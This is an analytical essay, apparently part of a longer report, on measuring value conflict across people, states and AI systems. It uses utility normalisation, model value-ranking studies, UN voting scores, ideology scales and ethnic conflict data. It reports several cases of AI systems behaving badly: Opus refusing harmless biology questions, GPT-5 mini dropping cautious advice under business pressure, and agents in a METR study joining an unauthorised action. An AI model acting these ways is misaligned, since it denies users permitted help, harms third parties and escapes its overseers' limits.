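Economists have the same problem with utility, a number that represents how much a person prefers one outcome to another. If we double all of Alice's utilities, she will still make the same choices, so the unit is arbitrary, as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Alice's and Bob's utilities alone therefore can't show that Alice prefers coffee to tea more strongly than Bob prefers beer to vodka.

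One response is to rescale each person's utilities so that some statistic is the same for everyone. The statistic could be the range, from a person's worst outcome to their best, or the variance, which measures how widely their utilities are spread around their average. MacAskill and colleagues argue for equal variance because they think it most plausibly gives everyone an "equal say".

These options correspond to familiar kinds of budget. Suppose every issue is a yes-or-no decision, and each party gains its weight w whenever a decision goes its way. Across all possible combinations of decisions, the range of a party's utility is the sum of its weights, and the variance is a quarter of the sum of its squared weights. Equalizing ranges is therefore like giving everyone 100 points to divide among the issues, and equalizing variances is like giving everyone the same quadratic voting budget.

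For example, an AI system schedules delivery robots that wake two neighbours, Ana and Ben, and can spare only one of their streets. Both neighbours' goals conflict completely with the night deliveries. Ana gives the noise a weight of 0.8 and four other local issues 0.2 each. Ben gives the noise 0.6 and one other issue 0.4. Since everything else is equal, the system has the higher pairwise score with whichever neighbour has the higher weight for noise.

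| How the weights are set | Ana's weight for noise | Ben's weight for noise | Higher conflict with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.80 | 0.60 | Ana |
| Highest weight set to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Equal |
| Weights sum to 1 (equal ranges) | 0.50 | 0.60 | Ben |
| Squared weights sum to 1 (equal variances) | 0.89 | 0.83 | Ana |

Scaling to equal ranges favours people with few concerns, because each additional concern reduces the weight of all the others. Someone with a single concern gets a weight of 1 for it. Someone with nine equal concerns gets 0.11 for each with equal ranges, 0.33 with equal variances, and 1 if the analyst sets the highest weight to 1. This last method favours people who care about many things.

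Kierans and colleagues use weights as stated, which gives more influence to anyone who rates every issue 1.0. A budget prevents this by rescaling each person's weights to the same total, but it also treats someone who hardly cares about anything as the equal of someone who cares a lot. People's choices can't settle which treatment is right, because that depends on how much each person cares overall, which the rescaling removes.

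Philosophers have not settled the matter either. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a collaborator of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, says their search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense". It also notes that any method of this kind that always reaches efficient outcomes is vulnerable to lying, unless one party dictates the result. With equal ranges, Ana could raise her weight for noise from 0.5 to 1 by not mentioning her four smaller concerns. A company could do the same for its AI system by listing only one goal.

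In *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson writes about people who are unsure which moral theory is true, a problem with the same mathematical form. He argues that equal variances, among other methods, can lead to a series of choices that every theory under consideration ranks below the opposite choices.

Something similar could happen between people. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree on two yes-or-no decisions. The first is vital to Ana and trivial to Ben, and the second is the opposite. If the analyst rescales their utilities separately for each decision, both decisions are ties. Tossing coins to break the ties could then let each person get their way only on the decision they hardly care about, and both would have preferred the reverse. Rescaling once over both decisions avoids this, but then the weights depend on which decisions the analyst includes.

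### How AI systems rank values

A language model has no published list of importance weights, so researchers give it situations in which two values conflict and record which one its answer favours. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this with 3,307 values that had appeared in real conversations with Claude. They had language models write requests that set two of these values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph with no caveats, promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

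Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Each answer was scored with another model's scoring guide, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in over 70,000. Disagreement would be less common in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult and made many of them lean toward one value.

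Where the models disagreed most, their answers tended to differ by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Some other values, such as business effectiveness, varied more by model than by company, and some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others. These twelve models are now old, so the rankings have probably changed.

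The document a developer uses to specify a model's behaviour is not a sufficient source for the model's importance weights, because it can evidently leave much of the weighting open. Five OpenAI models that shared one published specification still diverged strongly in more than 26,000 scenarios, after the researchers had removed near-duplicates. Three models that judged whether answers complied with the specification agreed with one another only 68 to 77% of the time.

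Models can behave differently for reasons other than their values. Claude 4 Opus refused some harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus. For the person who wanted a study plan for synthetic biology, the result was the same as if Opus itself valued safety more, but giving Opus a higher weight for safety would misdescribe the cause.

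Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, measured something closer to the weights in the population model. He gave eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs, to two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, one from before and one from after the training that makes it follow instructions and behave acceptably. For each decision, each version ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability 50 times. First place earned five points, second place four, and so on. Park then divided each one's points by the total to get its weight.

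The training changed which groups the model favoured but barely reduced the overall imbalance between them. The model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings before the training and 28% afterwards, while the share putting customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The overall imbalance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the five weights and an equal 0.2 each, fell from 0.316 to 0.300. Both scores are about three quarters of 0.4, the maximum for this method, which a model would get by giving the same ranking every time.

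An equal ranking is not necessarily right. Customers may deserve more weight than shareholders in a decision about product safety, for example. But a company that uses such a model for advice takes on the model's priorities, and may not know what they are.

### What a weight means for an AI system

For a simple system, the weight can come from its objective. The recommender in the shopping case has a weight of 1.0 because maximizing checkout value is all it does. For a language model, the weight depends heavily on how someone asks.

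*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied ten more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It compared the models' answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values with their decisions in dilemmas, such as whether a country should build a project that would make it dominant in its region but devastate ecosystems downstream. Another model rated how strongly each answer reflected a value, from 1 to 6.

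Tradition had higher priority in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire for all ten models, by an average of 0.78 points. Conformity had lower priority for nine of them, by an average of 0.99 points. When the prompt demanded an immediate choice and ruled out compromise, security gained priority in all ten models and tradition lost priority in nine. An analyst could therefore get a high or low weight for tradition from the same model, depending on how urgent the question sounded.

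Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers asked each model to argue for one side of a dilemma, argue for the other, or decide without being assigned a side. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value was strongest when the model argued for it and weakest when the model argued against it. When the researchers told two models to treat one value as their supreme principle, that value became the top priority in every test. This happened even with power, which GPT-5.2 had ranked ninth and Qwen3-Max tenth.

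Park found much less flexibility in a different kind of test. He described 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is rising but still legal. He then added that the company faced bankruptcy, shareholder pressure or aggressive competitors. Without this pressure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the more cautious or ethical option every time. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini changed its majority recommendation in 15 of 60 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in one.

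The two studies are consistent if models readily play a role but are slower to adapt their advice to circumstances. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told the models what to argue or value, while Park described a situation and asked what the company should do. It therefore makes more sense to assign weights to a deployed system with its instructions than to a model in general. A retailer's chatbot and a patient's health assistant may run on the same model but need different weights for profit.

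Park's results also show that ranking models without putting them under pressure can miss differences between them. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 made identical choices at first, so any weight based on those choices would be the same for both. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini changed its advice in 78% of cases that affected third parties, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. A difference like that would matter to someone worried about unsafe food, although neither model changed its advice in Park's physical safety scenarios.

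Comparing these weights with people's is harder still. Methods that infer weights from choices usually give higher weights to people who choose more consistently, on the assumption that they care more. In the British survey, the people most interested in politics appeared to put about twice as much weight on a typical issue as the least interested, partly because they were less often unsure which candidate to choose. The same methods would assign an infinite weight to a model that gives the same answer in all 50 runs, because no finite weight makes a choice completely certain. A developer can also make a model's answers more consistent by reducing the randomness in how it selects words, which would raise its estimated weight on every issue without changing which option it favours.

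## Voting records, armed conflict and deployed agents

Records of votes and attacks show what parties did rather than what they told pollsters. Political scientists have spent decades turning such records into scores. Much of their material comes from the United Nations General Assembly, where each member state can vote for or against a resolution or abstain.

### Agreement between states

The usual score is S, which Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed in 1999. Count a yes as 3, an abstention as 2 and a no as 1. For each resolution, take the gap between two states' votes and divide it by 2, the largest possible gap. The average over all resolutions is the proportion of disagreement, D, and

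S = 1 − 2D

S runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. D is the pairwise score the population model would give two states if each resolution were an issue area, every weight were 1, and an abstention had a conflict of 0.5 with either a yes or a no. Any problem found with S could therefore also affect a misalignment score.

Researchers also calculate S by comparing two states' alliances. *Choice or Circumstance?* (Häge, 2011) found that this made Britain look much more similar to China than to the United States throughout the Cold War. Most states have few allies, and S counts two states as agreeing about every country that neither is allied with. The population model similarly assumes that an agent without a goal never conflicts with anyone.

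Häge's remedy is to compare D with E, the disagreement to expect if each state kept its number of allies but picked them at random:

corrected score = 1 − D/E

S is the special case in which E is always 0.5. In Häge's three examples, D and S stay the same while the corrected score changes a great deal:

| Share of countries each state is allied with | D | S | E | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
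| 50% and 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20% and 20% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.25 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

In the second row, the two states have no ally in common, so their alliances differ as much as possible given how few allies they have. In the third, every ally of one state is also an ally of the other.

The table uses Cohen's κ, which takes each state's own rate of forming alliances as given. For UN votes, Häge prefers Scott's π, which uses the average of the two states' rates. Voting no is no harder for a state than voting yes, so a state that votes no unusually often probably holds different views, and the correction for chance agreement shouldn't remove that difference.

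Correcting for chance also changes what the score measures. Suppose a person and an AI system each reject 10 of 100 proposals, and only one proposal is on both lists. They disagree on 18 proposals, the number expected by chance, so their corrected score is 0. The corrected score is useful for judging whether they reject proposals for similar reasons, but someone who wants to know how often they will clash needs the uncorrected disagreement rate of 18%.

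Signorino and Ritter suggested another remedy for alliance measures, which was to give powerful countries more weight. Häge objects that in 1985 the five largest powers would have contributed more than half of the result. Miller (2026), in *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, doubts that alliances clearly measure similar policies, because states sign them for many reasons, a problem that weighting cannot fix.

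### When the agenda changes

Suppose two states take opposite sides on a border war and agree on everything else. In the first year the Assembly votes on two resolutions about the war and eight about four other subjects. The next year the war gets worse, and the Assembly votes on eight resolutions about it, along with the same eight others.

| | Votes on the war | Other votes | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
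| Year 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Year 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Neither state has changed its position on anything, yet S has fallen from 0.60 to 0. If the analyst averages the votes within each of the five subjects and then averages the five results, D is 0.20 in both years. This works only while the list of subjects stays the same, because adding subjects on which the states agree lowers D.

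The UN General Assembly votes on some subjects far more often than others. In *The Preoccupation of the United Nations with Israel*, Becker, Hillman and colleagues (2014) examined every General Assembly resolution that went to a vote between January 1990 and June 2013. Israel was the target in 65% of the instances in which a resolution criticized a country. Two states that differ mainly over Israel will therefore look further apart in their voting records than two that differ just as strongly over a subject that rarely comes up.

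In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) used a statistical model to separate changes in states' positions from changes in the UN agenda. The model places each state on a single line according to its position toward the US-led international order, and it uses resolutions with nearly the same content in different sessions as fixed points. A changed vote on a recurring resolution is therefore evidence that a state's position has moved, while extra resolutions on an old dispute are not. Their estimates, which cover 1946 to 2012, were less sensitive to shifts in the agenda than existing measures. They also found that the choice of measure affects conclusions about the democratic peace, the idea that democracies rarely fight each other.

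A single line can miss disagreements, because two close allies of the United States can be next to each other on it and still quarrel over fishing rights. Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, object that the method assumes that there is one unchanging dimension of conflict and that recurring resolutions keep the same meaning from year to year. They cite research on similar methods for the US Congress, which found that such assumptions almost never hold. The assumption of one dimension may be less of a problem for the UN. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, found a stable second dimension, between richer and poorer countries, only from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s.

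Both approaches leave out resolutions that the Assembly adopts by consensus, without a vote. Between 1945 and 2011 these usually made up between 50 and 90% of the total. Häge and Hug show the effect with invented votes by the United States and the Soviet Union on ten resolutions a year. Each country votes the same way in both years, so D is 0.40 each year when all ten resolutions are counted. Two of the ten pass by consensus in the first year and four in the second, because other states have dropped their objections. Without the consensus decisions, D rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the two countries seem to move further apart even though neither has changed its votes.

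Some consensus decisions are important. The US State Department publishes a list of important UN votes, and in 1988 it began to include decisions made without a vote, starting with one on Afghanistan. Häge and Hug repeated a well-known study of foreign aid and found that whether donors seemed to favour countries that voted like them depended on how the researchers handled consensus decisions and chance agreement.

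### Mixed views that look moderate

Election researchers have also tried to summarize views on many issues in one number, by placing voters and politicians on a scale from liberal to conservative. Broockman (2016), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, describes a voter who wants open borders and also wants to ban gay people from teaching in public schools. One answer is liberal and the other conservative, so the voter lands in the middle of the scale. A legislator who wants modest limits on immigration and supports civil unions but not same-sex marriage gives two conservative answers and lands at the far conservative end. The scale measures how consistently people take one side, so it makes the voter look moderate when their views are actually mixed.

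In another of Broockman's examples, a legislator represents five voters on five issues. Each voter takes the liberal side on three issues and the conservative side on two, but which issues these are varies by voter, and three of the five voters are liberal on every issue. A legislator who always follows the majority takes the liberal side on all five issues and scores 1.0, while every voter scores 0.6. To match the voters' score, the legislator would have to go against the majority on two issues.

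| Legislator's votes | Score on the scale | Distance from each voter on the scale | Average conflict, issue by issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on all five | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Liberal on three, conservative on two | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |

The second legislator looks like a perfect match on an ideology scale but disagrees with the voters more often. The scale averages each person's positions before comparing people, which discards the information about who disagrees on what. The overall score of Kierans and colleagues doesn't have this defect, because they compare goals within each area before they average.

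Broockman used real opinions to test how much this matters. The fullest account is in the dissertation *Public Opinion and Political Representation* (Broockman, 2015), which contains an earlier version of the article. Americans chose among seven concrete policies, numbered 1 to 7, on each of twelve issues, such as taxes, abortion and gun control. Policy 3 was the typical Democratic position and policy 5 the typical Republican one. Policies 1, 2, 6 and 7 were more extreme than almost anything the parties' politicians support.

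When Broockman averaged each person's answers across the issues, nearly everyone's average was close to the middle. But on the typical issue, about 45% of people chose one of the four extreme policies. State legislators who answered the same questions chose extreme policies slightly less often, and 18% of each group chose the moderate policy at point 4. An influential study by Joseph Bafumi and Michael Herron had used a single scale and concluded that 90% of voters are more moderate than their representatives in Congress.

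People in the middle of a standard ideology scale were no more likely than others to support moderate policies. Those who knew the most about politics had the most extreme scores on the scale, but they were less likely than others to want policies more extreme than the parties'. Comparing views issue by issue also revealed conflicts that a scale could not show. On some issues, both parties differed from many voters in the same direction. For instance, both declined to raise taxes on the wealthy by large amounts.

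Broockman acknowledges that the legislators were a convenience sample, that placing policies on the seven points relied on human judgement, and that other issues might give different results.

When Broockman asked 515 people the same questions twice, most evidently had lasting views on particular issues that an ideology score can't supply. Two answers to the same question had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with only 0.13 for answers to questions on different issues. Defenders of a single scale argue that people's answers on different issues look unrelated because they make mistakes in applying one underlying ideology to particular questions, and that averaging removes these mistakes. If that were so, the two correlations should have been similar.

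Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, made a more careful case for one dimension. They built a model that separates people with genuinely moderate views from people who answer carelessly and people whose views don't fit the scale. Fowler told Third Way, a US think tank, that one dimension describes about 70% of survey respondents well. That share depends on how well the model identifies the people who don't fit. The model checks for random answers or for a cluster of people with a distinctive set of views, so it may classify someone with an unusual mixture of views as a moderate.

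Even if the figure is right, a single scale would misplace three in ten people, which is a large group. A scale that correctly predicts which side someone takes may also be a poor guide to how far they would go. A single scale suits politicians better. In Broockman's data, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in legislators' answers but only about 59% in the public's. One number fairly summarizes agents who take the same side on nearly every issue, and an analyst can check whether they do before using it.

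Comparing legislators' actual votes with opinion in their districts avoids scales. Matsusaka (2024) did this for 4,094 votes on 32 laws in nine US states and found that legislators sided with the majority in their district 66% of the time. Earlier studies had found that states with more liberal citizens have more liberal policies, but that particular policies match what the majority wants only about half the time.

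Both findings can be true, because a correlation doesn't measure agreement. Matsusaka (2026) calls the correlation "responsiveness" and contrasts it with congruence, which is how close a legislator's position is to what citizens want. Suppose voters in three districts want to spend $8,000, $10,000 and $12,000 per pupil, and their legislators vote for $11,000, $13,000 and $15,000. Responsiveness is perfect, yet every legislator votes for $3,000 more than the voters want. A shopping assistant could likewise spend more for customers with bigger budgets and still exceed every budget by the same amount.

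### Which populations fight

Wars are a harder test of population measures than votes are. *Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2011) tests whether ethnically polarized or fractionalized countries have more civil conflict, as the theory of Esteban and Ray predicts. The data cover 138 countries from 1960 to 2008 in five-year periods, giving 1,125 observations. A country counted as in conflict during a period if fighting involving its government caused at least 25 battle deaths in any year of that period.

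Esteban and colleagues took the ethnic groups from a list that the political scientist James Fearon had compiled without regard to which groups were hostile to each other. They measured the distance between groups by language, because past fighting drives attitudes apart and asking about attitudes would have been circular. Spanish and Basque belong to unrelated families, so their distance is 1. Spanish and Catalan share seven of a possible fifteen branches on the family tree of languages, which gives a distance of 0.04 with the researchers' preferred formula and 0.32 with Fearon's. Both formulas use the same evidence, so the researchers had to choose these values, much as Kierans and colleagues had to choose conflict values.

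The table gives the estimated chance of conflict when a country moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile on each measure, with everything else at its average.

| Definition of conflict | Polarization | Fractionalization |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25 deaths in a year | 13% to 29% | 12% to 25% |
| The same, with at least 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict | 7% to 17% | 7% to 16% |
| At least 1,000 deaths in a year | 3% to 10% | 3% to 6% |

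Both effects are large, and each remains when the other measure is held constant. They are similar in size except for the deadliest wars, where polarization matters more. Earlier studies had found little or no link between fractionalization and civil war. The analysis controlled for population, income, terrain, natural resources, democracy and earlier conflict, but because it compares countries, it can't prove that ethnic divisions caused the fighting.

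The study also included the Gini index G, which matches the area score of a large population when conflicts vary in degree. G had a weak negative relationship with conflict that was not statistically significant in most of the variations. Esteban and colleagues divided G by population, as their theory requires, so this was not a direct test of the area score. Still, the result does not support the idea that the average distance between two random citizens predicts war once polarization and fractionalization are known.

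The effects also depended on what the winner stood to gain, as the theory predicts. Esteban and colleagues used oil reserves as a proxy for divisible spoils and autocracy as a proxy for the winner's power to impose its policies on everyone. Polarization had a stronger effect where the winner could impose its policies, and fractionalization had a stronger effect where there were more spoils to divide. Oil and diamonds had no significant effect by themselves.

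The measures still don't predict conflict well in individual countries. Among countries with middling fractionalization, Sri Lanka, Estonia and Guatemala have some of the highest polarization. Sri Lanka had 26 years of conflict in the period and Guatemala had 30, but Estonia had none. China and Haiti scored low on both measures but had conflicts. Even at the 80th percentile of polarization, a country had an estimated 71% chance of no conflict in a five-year period.

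Defining the groups also requires judgement. Language can't be used to separate the sides in Rwanda, Burundi or Somalia, because everyone in each country shares the same one. The threshold of 25 deaths is the same for every country, so a large country is more likely to cross it than a small one. The researchers could only partly correct for this by including population in the analysis.

### Actions and the reasons for them

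The record for AI agents is much shorter. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an unauthorised action, so agents in one system don't always act alike. We can't infer the agents' goals or weights from these counts, because an agent that held back may have wanted the same result but lacked the opportunity, and one that joined may have followed the others without caring much about the outcome.

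States' votes raise similar doubts. Häge and Hug note that a government may support a resolution because a stronger country has threatened it, because it has traded its vote for support on another matter, or because it doesn't want people at home to see it lose. *Using Committee Amendments to Improve Estimates of State Foreign Policy Preferences* argues that the preferences a vote reveals also depend on the stage at which states cast it. For countries away from the centre, votes on amendments in committee gave more precise estimates than final votes.

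A record of votes or armed conflict is good evidence that a clash took place and of who was on each side. It is weaker evidence of what the parties wanted or how much they cared. If it shows no clash, the parties may have agreed, one side may have been afraid to act, or the issue may never have come up. Complaints about an AI assistant leave out the conversations without a dispute, just as votes alone leave out decisions made by consensus. A company that logs only complaints can't tell whether 50 disputes about refunds arose from 100 conversations or from 100,000. It could tell if it logged every conversation and sorted them by issues chosen in advance, though it would still miss customers who were unhappy but said nothing.
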